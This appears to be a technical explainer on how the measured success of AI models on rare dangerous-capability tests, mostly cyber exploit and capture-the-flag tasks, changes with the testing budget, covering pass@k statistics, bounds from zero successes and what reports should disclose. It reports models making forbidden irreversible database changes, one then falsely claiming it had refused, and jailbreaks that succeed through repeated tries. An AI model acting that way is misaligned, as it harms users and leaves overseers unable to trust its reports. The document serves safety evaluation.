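# How success on rare-capability evaluations changes as test budgets grow, and whether sharp thresholds appear

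## What a test budget is and what counts as a sharp threshold

A rare-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something it rarely succeeds at. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers mostly run these evaluations on abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. The paper *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* calls these tests dangerous capability evaluations and argues that developers and policymakers need them for decisions about training and deployment.

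Language models generate their output partly at random, so the same model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Test results therefore depend on the test budget, which is the number of runs, the length allowed for each run, and the number of tasks. The question is how measured success changes as the budget grows, and in particular whether it rises gradually or jumps from almost never to nearly always.

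The running example is a suite of 50 cyber tasks, or test items. In each one, the model must find a secret string stored on a vulnerable practice machine, a format called capture the flag. The model succeeds on each item about once in 200 attempts, where an attempt is one run from a fresh start. An evaluator who tries each item once has a 78% chance of seeing no successes.

Real evaluations have found similarly rare successes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gave OpenAI's o3 model a piece of the Linux kernel containing a bug he had already found by hand. The model found the bug in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines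 of code, and in 1 of 100 when given about 12,000. The set of tasks that models rarely solve keeps changing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the newest models of spring 2026 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, so the tasks in the running example have to be harder than those.

### Why one success in 200 matters

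One reason is that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Anthropic's plain-language account of that work, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million tries in deployment. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.5% in 5,000 test runs and 63% in a million tries after deployment.

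A single determined actor can also retry. Carlini and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the OpenBSD operating system about a thousand times for under $20,000, and one of those runs found a 27-year-old flaw. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of a rare success should include the failed runs.

However, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit against a real target, which makes reliability valuable. Reliability matters less if the attacker can rehearse privately on a copy of the same software, fail 199 times there, and use only the finished exploit on the target. Whether that is feasible depends on the threat. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says more generally that a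 dangerous-capability evaluation should examine how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. That depends partly on how many tries the path allows.

### Attempts, length and items

An evaluator can use a larger test budget to run more attempts per item, allow more tokens or turns within each attempt, or test more items. Increasing one of these is a poor substitute for increasing another. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and a turn is one round of the model acting and receiving the result.

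More attempts at the same item give a more precise estimate of how often the model solves it. After five attempts, the measured rate can only be a multiple of 20%, so a true rate of 0.5% will almost always show up as zero. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses this problem by following a shallow first pass with a deep run of 150 samples, to find which prompts left unresolved by the first pass later reveal a failure. The overall failure rate can look stable while many such prompts remain undiscovered.

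More tokens or turns let an attempt get further, which changes the success rate per attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a search tool that is asked for the nationality of a film's director. Unless the model already knows the director from training, it must look up who directed the film and then look up that person. If it is allowed only one search, it cannot make the second query, and restarting it a thousand times does not help. Similarly, in a cyber task, the model has to scan the machine before it knows which service to attack.

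Zhai and colleagues measure this with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction. They suggest comparing the gain from doubling k with the gain from adding one round. The comparison is useful, but the two steps rarely take the same amount of compute. At 64 attempts, doubling k adds 64 runs, while one more round adds a little to each existing run.

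Testing more items shows whether a result on a few tasks is typical, but it does not raise the expected success rate. Carlini and colleagues did a single run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. That gives a good estimate of the overall success rate but almost no information about where a second try would succeed. Heelan's experiment used a hundred runs on one bug, so it gives little information about other bugs.

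The designs differ a great deal. The largest token budgets here come from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Items | Attempts per item | Limit on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag suite, McFadyen and colleagues | 71 | 5 | 50 million tokens |
| Browser-engine exploits, Cheng and colleagues | 41 | 3 | 300 turns |
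| Two-step search questions, Zhai and colleagues | 100 | 64 at each depth | 0 to 5 rounds |
| Known Linux bug, Heelan | 1 | 100 | one prompt, no tools |

The three budgets multiply, so the capture-the-flag row comes to 355 attempts and up to 17.75 billion tokens for each model. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with the same 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, which would put the suite at roughly $3,550. Raising the attempts per item from 5 to 200, enough to expect one success at the rate in the running example, would raise the cost to about $142,000. Evaluators therefore have to choose how to use a limited budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the main choice as whether to use the budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several short ones.

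### From one attempt to many

The single-attempt success rate, p, or pass@1, is the probability that one attempt at a given item succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

If the attempts are independent, the formula takes two steps. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. At least one succeeds in every other case:

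pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.005, two attempts both fail with probability 0.995 × 0.995 = 0.990025, so pass@2 is just under 1%. The chance of at least one success rises to 4.9% with 10 attempts, 39% with 100, 63% with 200 and 99.3% with 1,000. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average will therefore fail all 200 attempts in a batch more than a third of the time. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also reads this curve as the distribution of the number of attempts needed to get the first success.

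*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) defines pass@k for a suite as the average of the items' separate pass@k values. This can differ from the pass@k calculated from the suite's average single-attempt rate. Suppose a suite has ten items, each with p = 0.5%. Pass@100 is 39%. If instead one item has p = 5% and the other nine are impossible for the model, the average single-attempt rate is still 0.5%, but pass@100 is only about 10%.

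There is a further trap in estimating pass@k from data. An evaluator who sees one success in 200 attempts might put 0.5% into the formula and report a pass@100 of 39%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut gives answers that are too low on average. Its remedy, now standard, is to ask how often a random batch of k from the n recorded attempts would contain at least one of the c successes:

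estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A random batch of 100 of the 200 attempts includes the one success half the time, so the estimate is 50%. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single success. The method also needs at least k recorded attempts.

The formula applies only to independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes a model that reflects on its earlier failures, code repair guided by error messages, and jailbreaks that an attacker adapts after each refusal. A model or attacker that learns from failure may do better than the formula predicts. Such learning can also happen within what an evaluator counts as one attempt. In the main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single run, so their pass@1 is not comparable with the pass@1 of a test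 that accepts one answer.

Pass@k also requires a way to tell success from failure. This is easy in capture the flag, where the string is either right or wrong. For memory bugs, Carlini and colleagues used Address Sanitizer, which detects the faulty memory access directly, and all 112 Firefox bugs they had reported with its help proved genuine. Heelan had no such tool, and o3 produced 28 false reports alongside its 8 correct finds. On the larger body of code, he put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. A hundred attempts are much less useful to someone who must check every report by hand.

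The checker's definition of success alone can change the score. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched vulnerabilities, Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview if the model had to use the intended flaw, and 226 if any route to the flag counted.

### Measuring sharpness

*Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) surveys sharp thresholds, which have a precise definition in mathematics. For example, the probability that at least a third of N biased coins land heads goes from near 0 to near 1 as each coin's chance of heads rises past one third. The width of the interval over which this happens shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as many coins makes it ten times narrower. A threshold is sharp if the width of this interval, divided by the critical value (where the probability is one half), tends to zero as the system grows.

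An evaluation has one model, one suite and one curve, with no growing N, but we can still judge the width of a transition relative to its position. Pharmacology and biochemistry have long used a ratio to do this. Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen (2013), in *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, describe how steeply a cell responds to a signal by dividing the signal level that gives 90% of the maximum response by the level that gives 10%. The ratio is 81 for an ordinary binding curve and might be 3 for a strongly switch-like response.

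The transition window applies the same ratio to test budgets. It is the budget at which success reaches 90% divided by the budget at which it reaches 10%. A sharp threshold is a rise from rare to usual success over a range of budgets that is narrow relative to the budget where it happens. For one item in the running example, pass@k reaches 10% at about 21 attempts and 90% at about 460, so the window is about 22 and the climb is slow. An item that went from 10% at 9 million tokens to 90% at 12 million would have a window of 1.3, which is hard to describe as anything but a jump. There is no agreed cut-off between the two, so it is better to report the ratio than to just call a rise sharp or slow.

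Some curves have no window in this sense. If success levels off at 60%, it never reaches 90%, and the evaluator should report the plateau instead. The biochemical version avoids this problem by measuring against the maximum, but it treats a plateau of 6% like one of 96%. The spacing of the tested budgets also limits how precisely the window can be measured. Someone who tests only at 1 million and 10 million tokens, and sees 5% and then 95%, knows only that the window is less than a factor of 10.

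### What exactly has jumped

People use "jump" for different events. Sometimes they mean that one model is more capable than another. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two. Luck can't explain that difference. The question here is whether a single model's success jumps when its budget grows, and this comparison doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would have done with ten times the tokens.

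Sometimes a success appears for the first time even though the model's success rate has not changed. Suppose two evaluators each make 100 attempts at the same item, with a success probability of p = 0.5% per attempt. Each has a 39% chance of seeing a success, so there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them does. That evaluator will report that the model can do the task, and the other will report that it showed no sign of being able to. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) works through the general case for labels of task difficulty. If an item has probability q of getting a label in one evaluation, two evaluations both apply it with probability q², and at least one does with probability 2q − q². The difference between those figures is the probability that the two evaluations disagree because of sampling alone.

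Sometimes a verdict changes because a score has moved slightly and crossed the pass mark. If the pass mark is half of the 50 items, going from 24 solved to 26 turns a fail into a pass. Conversely, a large rise can leave the verdict unchanged. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That sixfold rise changes the verdict if the pass mark is 25% but not if it is 50%.

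If success rises smoothly with budget, an evaluator can measure it at 10, 30 and 100 attempts, or at a few modest token limits, and extrapolate to a well-funded attacker's budget. If it jumps, the measurements below the jump will all be close to zero, and the evaluator can't tell from them whether the jump will come at the next doubling of the budget or never. A near-zero success rate on a small budget would then be weak evidence of safety at a large one, and the evaluator would have to run the large test or find some other sign that the jump is near.

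## Setting the budget and reading a result of zero successes

An evaluator has to settle four things before the first run, in this order because each answer informs the next: which actor the test represents and what that actor can spend, the smallest success rate that would matter if that actor were using the model, how many attempts it takes to detect that rate, and the token cap on each attempt. An evaluator who starts from the number of runs the money covers will get a score, but may not be able to say what a score of zero rules out.

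### From the actor to the number of attempts

Attackers differ in how many failures they can tolerate. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber abilities, contrasts two cases. Criminals who attack many targets can retry after failing and tolerate a low success rate, so money is their main limit. A state-backed group attacking one live system may get only a few tries before defenders notice. For that group, a success rate of 20% per attempt might be the smallest worth worrying about, and 14 attempts are enough to test for it. Testing for the lower success rates that matter to the criminals takes many more attempts.

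Suppose this attacker has $10,000 and each attempt costs $10, so they can make 1,000 attempts. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 10%, the success rate per attempt must stay below about 0.01%, the value of p that solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.9. If a 50% chance is acceptable, the limit rises to about 0.07%. Which chance is tolerable depends on the harm a success would cause. Irregular suggests spending on evaluation in proportion to the possible damage, and adding a buffer because real attackers may have better agents or prompts than the test does.

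For a 95% chance of at least one success, set the probability that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is −2.996, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. For a 99% chance, n is about 4.6/p, which is about 50% more attempts.

| Smallest rate that matters | Attempts at one item | Cost at $10 an attempt |
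|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.5% | 598 | $5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $299,560 |

The $10 figure is AISI's average cost per run at its 50-million-token cap, where the most expensive run cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 iterations cost under $1 on easy challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. These costs are for a single item. Testing each of the 50 items in the running example for a success rate of 0.5% would take 29,900 attempts, which would cost about $299,000 at $10 each.

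### What zero successes rule out

The same equation gives the bound after a test has failed every time. Fix n, solve for p, and the largest success rate that would still produce n straight failures 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal treatment to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

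For 0 successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound is 1%. This means that success rates above 1% would make 300 straight failures quite surprising, while lower rates would not. The bound is not an estimate of the success rate. A rate of 0.5%, as in the running example, produces 300 straight failures 22% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts fails every time with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, and so is nearly certain to succeed at least once. The evaluator's zero successes are compatible with that rate, and also with a model that can't do the task at all.

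More generally, n failures in a row are consistent with an attacker succeeding within K attempts with a probability of up to 1 − 0.05^(K/n). An evaluator who makes as many attempts as the attacker and never succeeds has ruled out very little, because this upper bound is still 95%. Lowering the bound to 50% takes 4.3 times as many attempts as the attacker has, and lowering it to 10% takes 28 times as many. If the attacker has $10,000, meeting the 10% standard would cost the evaluator about $284,000 for one item.

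The rule of three doesn't apply when there are a few successes, so evaluators usually use the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the success rate that would produce the observed count or fewer with 2.5% probability, and its lower end is the rate that would produce the observed count or more with the same probability. For 0 successes in 300 attempts, the upper end is 1.2% rather than the rule of three's 1.0%, because a two-sided interval allows half of the 5% error at each end. Reports should say whether their bound is one-sided or two-sided.

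The bound also depends on how the attempts are distributed across items. If an evaluator makes six attempts on each of the 50 items, 300 in total, and never sees a success, the average success rate over those items is probably below 1%. But six failures on a single item are consistent with a success rate as high as 39% on that item. The bound is weaker still for tasks outside the suite if the tested items tend to fail together.

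Kaur asks how far a benchmark result with no harmful outputs should move someone's beliefs. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, getting no harmful outputs on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who began at 50% for the higher rate should therefore end at about 44%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. The benchmark is therefore close to useless for rare failures, though it is useful for common ones.

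Evaluators can also get more evidence by making each attempt more informative. Kaur considers a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure of that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. These rates are illustrative, and real procedures will rarely discriminate so well. Before running 3,000 attempts, it is still worth considering whether better tools, a hint or a higher token cap would make each attempt more likely to succeed. A failure despite a hint is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than a failure without one. But a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous models provides no evidence, even if its success rate is high.

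### How often a single run misses real damage

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how misleading one clean run can be. The benchmark, AgentRelBench, measures damage rather than capability, but the same arithmetic applies. A model works on 20 customer-service and IT tasks with access to a simulated company's database. One task involves a change that first needs a board's approval. A run counts as damaging if the model makes an irreversible change outside the task's scope. A program detects these changes by comparing the database before and after the run. Khurdi made 2,128 runs with nine models, mostly 8 or 16 runs per task.

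No model caused damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. Among the models Khurdi used for development, 13 pairs of model and task produced damage at least once, and a single run of such a pair caused no damage 80% of the time. Three further models, held out for confirmation, produced only five such pairs. These caused damage in 12 of 16, 10 of 16, 4 of 16, 12 of 32 and 4 of 32 runs, so the share of runs without damage averages 57.5%. Khurdi had set a minimum of eight pairs in advance and reports the 57.5% figure as underpowered.

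The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, and an auditor needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, and at the lower end the auditor needs about 55 runs. Auditors planning a test from a measured rate should use the lower end of its interval.

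The 80% figure is probably too low for rare failures. A pair enters the average only if it did damage at least once, and a pair with a 1% damage rate does so in eight runs only 8% of the time. The pairs that a single run is most likely to miss are therefore mostly absent. The finding that no task fails every time is also narrower than it sounds. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent without being certain, and zero always-failing pairs among the five held-out ones leaves room for a true share of 45%. (The rule of three would give 60% here, because the approximation is poor for small samples.)

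A result of zero successes can also come from how the runs are scored. In 12 of 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but reported that it had refused. A grader reading only the transcript would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals.

### Cost per success and the token cap

The last choice is how long each attempt may run. To help with this, Irregular proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. An attack with a lower success rate can cost less per success. On a challenge about misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

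Estimates of cost per success have all the uncertainty of the success rate. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of about 4.16%. If that was the count, the exact interval for the success rate would put the cost per success anywhere between $190 and $38,000.

Successful runs in the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because they stop at the goal while failed runs can continue to the limit. The token cap therefore mostly determines what failures cost. Here is an invented case with 1,000 runs at each cap, ignoring the small saving from runs that stop early:

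| Cap on one run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $2 | 10 | $2,000 | $200 |
| $5 | 40 | $5,000 | $125 |
| $10 | 50 | $10,000 | $200 |

With a very low cap, almost no run has time to finish, so nearly all the money goes to failed runs. Raising the cap lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Eventually most of the runs still going have made a fatal error or are stuck, so extra spending yields few more successes. Raising the cap from $5 to $10 costs another $5,000 and yields ten more successes, at $500 each, which raises the average cost per success. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success fell and then rose on subsets of their difficult challenges.

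AISI recommends finding the cap with the lowest cost per success, as a way to measure capability without overspending. This works if the test represents an attacker who wants cheap successes, since such an attacker would choose the $5 cap. It works less well for finding out what the model can do at all, because it misses the ten additional successes at $10, and an attacker with a valuable target might pay $500 for one. If the cost per success is still falling at the highest cap tested, that cap is too low for either purpose.

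The low point also depends on the tasks. AISI's simulated corporate network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap based on the low point for shorter tasks could therefore produce zero successes on The Last Ones, no matter how many attempts were made.

With no successes, an evaluator can't calculate the cost per success, but the rule of three gives a lower limit. If n attempts costing c each all fail, the success rate is at most about 3/n, so the cost per success is at least about cn/3, a third of the money spent. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 probably costs more than $3,300 per success at that cap. If the evaluator stopped after spending $2, the lower limit is 67 cents. Irregular uses these two examples to argue that any report of an unsolved task must state how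 much the evaluator spent. Irregular also treats zero successes as a likely capability threshold, which seems too strong unless the evaluator spent a lot.

### How large a budget is fair

One reason to test with very large budgets is that some attackers have them. McFadyen and colleagues note that success at high budgets is informative about well-resourced actors, and success at low budgets about misuse by people with less money. AISI adds that if success is still rising at the budget cap, the score is only a lower bound, and that more people will be able to afford today's expensive runs as token prices fall.

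OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, includes a test on this scale. The model, using up to 64 subagents, looked for unknown flaws in a widely used browser while OpenAI's experts supervised it without giving it ideas. It had a working exploit after 29 hours. The browser build it had attacked lacked some production defences, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. If the test had been capped at two hours, it might well have recorded no successes.

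The objection is that such tests overstate what ordinary misusers could do, since they need more than tokens. Irregular points out that an unsophisticated actor who can't reproduce the evaluator's tooling faces a higher effective cost. Evaluators also often remove obstacles that the public would meet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives cyber results for Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. The public gets Fable 5.1, whose safeguards triggered so consistently on these tests that Anthropic puts its cyber performance close to that of the older Opus 4.8. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, some models were told after each submission whether it was correct, feedback that not every attacker would have.

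The objection is a fairly weak argument against high token caps at current prices, because almost anyone can afford a run that costs $10, or even $60. It is stronger against tests that assume thousands of attempts, expert tooling or no safeguards. Evaluators can also cover several budgets with one set of runs if they set the cap for the best-resourced actor of concern and record when each success came, which shows whether a shorter run would have succeeded. Short runs can't show the results at larger budgets in this way. The method may fail if the model knows its budget and paces itself accordingly.

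AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether the number of tasks within a model's reach stops rising with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two of five runs solve it, to exclude lucky one-offs. A task that the model solves in 10% of runs would pass that test only 8% of the time. The count could therefore stop rising while rare successes were still appearing, and those successes may be the important result when the capability is dangerous.

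### What a report must disclose

To interpret a low score, a reader needs:

- the number of items, the attempts at each and the exact count of successes
- the cap on each attempt in tokens, turns, time or money, and how many runs hit it
- the total sum spent, including human help
- the tools, the number of answers allowed per attempt and any feedback on them
- how the evaluator checked success, and how refusals and safeguards affected the score

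A score can be impossible to interpret if its counts are missing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits selected developers' reports, found that an Anthropic result counted tasks at pass@30, while a Gemini evaluation used 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge. If a challenge remains unsolved after 5 attempts, the success rate could still be 45%, and after 30 attempts it could be 9.5%. A result reported as 0% with no denominator or rounding rule could still include some successes.

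Recent reports on cyber capabilities differ in how much of this information their text includes. ExploitBench tests exploits for a browser engine, and SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering of compiled programs.

| Test and evaluator | Attempts per item | Limit on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, Anthropic | 5 in each of two modes | 300 turns |
| ExploitGym, Anthropic | not stated | 2 or 6 hours |
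| ExploitBench, OpenAI | 5 | not stated |
| ExploitGym, OpenAI | not stated | token cap, size not stated |
| SRE-Bench, OpenAI | 4 | not stated |
| FrontierCyber, Irregular | not stated | not stated |
| The Last Ones, AISI | 10 for the leading models | 100 million tokens |

The last two rows show the difference this makes. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges but none in the hardest group, Elite, which OpenAI says has seven. If Irregular made one attempt at each, the average success rate on those seven could be as high as 35%. With 10 attempts each the limit is 4.2%, and with 300 each it is 0.14%. A reader can't tell which of these limits applies. On The Last Ones, AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, so Claude Opus 4.6 had no full success in its own 10 and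 its success rate could be as high as 26%. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, which gives some idea of how far it was from finishing.

Refusals alone can change whether a model passes an evaluation. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a pass mark. Counting every refusal as a success raises the score to 90%. OpenAI reports both figures, so readers can see that the lower one at least partly reflects the model's safety training.

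The same system card includes a score of zero that is harder to explain. In a protein-binding test, the model had to pick the one true binder from five candidates without being told there was only one. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, and so did a version trained without refusals. Naming one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, so the score can't be explained just by the models being unable to predict binding. They may have named several candidates, or none. OpenAI has retired the test, citing other limitations, including a variable name that let some earlier versions of the model infer that there was only one true binder.

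## Working out what shape of curve to expect

An evaluator can predict much about the curve's shape before running any tests. If every attempt starts afresh and the success rate per attempt on each item stays fixed, overall success rises gradually with the number of attempts, whatever the mix of easy and hard items. A sharp threshold requires another factor, such as progress that the model keeps between attempts or a task that takes a minimum number of tokens.

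### One item

Suppose a model succeeds on an item in 1% of attempts. The first attempt adds one percentage point to the chance of at least one success. The 101st attempt matters only if the first 100 have all failed, which happens 37% of the time, so it adds only 0.37 points. In general, if the success rate per attempt is p, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)^k, which shrinks as k grows. On a linear axis, the curve is therefore steepest at the start and flattens from there.

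People usually plot attempts on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the budget, and there the same curve looks quite different. Doubling the attempts squares the probability that they all fail. Squaring hardly changes a number near 1, but it takes a large bite out of a number near one half:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Points gained by doubling |
|---|---|---|
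| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.8 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 12.6 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 24.9 |
| 256 | 92.4% | 7.0 |

The curve is S-shaped, even though the 50th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. A reader could mistake the rise around 50 attempts for the point where the model becomes able to do the task.

Reaching a success probability S takes ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − p) attempts. With p = 0.01, that gives roughly 10 attempts for 10% and 230 for 90%. The ratio between them, the transition window, is about 22, as it was for p = 0.005, because ln(1 − p) cancels and leaves ln(0.1) / ln(0.9). This holds for any p small enough that a single attempt succeeds less than 10% of the time. Making an item ten times harder shifts the S-curve to the right by a factor of ten without changing its shape.

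### A limit on how fast a suite can rise

Real suites mix easy and hard items, and one might hope (or fear) that some mixture would produce a jump. None can. Let u = (1 − p)^k be the probability that k attempts at an item all fail. After 2k attempts that probability is u², so doubling the attempts raises the item's pass@k by

(1 − u²) − (1 − u) = u − u²

The gain from doubling the budget, u − u², is largest at u = ½, where it equals ¼. No item can gain more than 25 percentage points from a doubling, so the average over the items can't either. The average rises by the full 25 points only if every item has a success rate of exactly 50% before the doubling. For a tenfold increase, the gain is u − u^10, which peaks at just under 70 points, when an item's success rate rises from 23% to 92%.

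An evaluator who knows the suite's success rate at one budget can set a tighter limit on its success rate at larger budgets. Multiplying the attempts by m changes each item's u to u^m. Because the graph of u^m bends upwards, the average of u^m is never less than U^m, where U is the average of u over the items. So pass@k can rise to at most 1 − U^m. If pass@100 is really 1%, then pass@1,000 is at most 9.6% and pass@10,000 at most 63%. By the same inequality, a suite that has just reached 10% needs at least 22 times as many attempts to reach 90%. Mixing items can widen the transition window but can't make it narrower than the window for one item.

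These limits apply to the true curve, but an estimated curve can exceed them. With one success in 200 attempts, the standard estimator gives 50% for pass@100 and 100% for pass@200, a gain of 50 points from one doubling. An evaluator who sees such a rise near the right-hand end of the graph should suspect that the estimator produced it.

The derivation assumes a fixed p for each item and fresh attempts. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) tested the first assumption on recorded answers from a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model. The model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If a problem's success rate had drifted between sessions, attempts from the same session would have tended to agree more than attempts from different sessions. The extra agreement was 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rates were practically constant. This is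 good evidence that p stays fixed when a model repeatedly answers the same question, but weaker evidence for cyber agents, whose practice machines may respond slowly one day or break the next.

The 25-point limit doesn't require p to be strictly constant. Bay and Yearick use de Finetti's classical result that if the order of the attempts carries no information, and the sequence could go on indefinitely, the attempts behave as though someone had first drawn a success rate at random and then made independent attempts at that rate. That is another mixture, and the limit covers all mixtures. Good and bad days therefore can't produce a jump, which would require later attempts to be systematically different from earlier ones.

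### Why hard items slow the whole suite

For a single item, the probability of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. Across whole suites, researchers have repeatedly found a much slower decline that follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by the same modest factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

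Their theorem concerns the difficulty distribution, meaning how the single-attempt success rates are spread over the items, and only the part of it close to zero. Suppose the density of items with success rate p is about C·p^(b−1) when p is small, for some positive constants C and b. Then for large k,

−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and Γ(1) = 1. Once pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of items still unsolved, so that share falls by a factor of 10^b with each tenfold increase in attempts. If b is below 1, the density keeps rising as p approaches 0. The smaller b is, the more items pile up there and the more slowly the suite improves. The paper also proves the converse, that under mild conditions a suite that follows this power law must have this pile-up.

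After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the items whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and hardly any of those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of items with p below 1/k. Each item's chance of having been solved goes from low to high as k passes 1/p, but there are always harder items for which k is still too small.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, their density is 50 throughout that range. Then C = 50 and b = 1, and the theorem gives an unsolved share of 50/k, which is 5% after 1,000 attempts and 0.5% after 10,000. The exact integral, which is easy to work out by hand, gives practically the same numbers.

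To see whether real difficulty distributions look like this, Schaeffer and colleagues used attempts that Brown and colleagues had recorded in 2024. Seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had each made 10,000 attempts at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. As attempts increased, the failure probability on each problem fell exponentially, while the average over problems followed a power law. The single-attempt success rates clustered near zero in roughly the required way, and the exponents Schaeffer and colleagues derived from this clustering closely matched those they got by fitting the curves directly.

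The first of these findings is less informative than it seems. The estimator for a single problem uses only the number of attempts and the number of successes, so its curve will look roughly exponential whatever order the successes came in. The pile-up is more informative because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will have one.

The appendix to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* lists the fitted constants. The exponent b rises steadily with model size, from 0.194 to 0.370. Putting the constants for the smallest and largest models back into the formula gives these curves:

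| Attempts per problem | Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 87% |

No tenfold increase in attempts adds more than about 30 percentage points, well below the limit of 70. The larger model passes 10% at around 5 attempts and would reach 90% at around 20,000 if the fit still held there, so its transition window is a factor of about 4,200.

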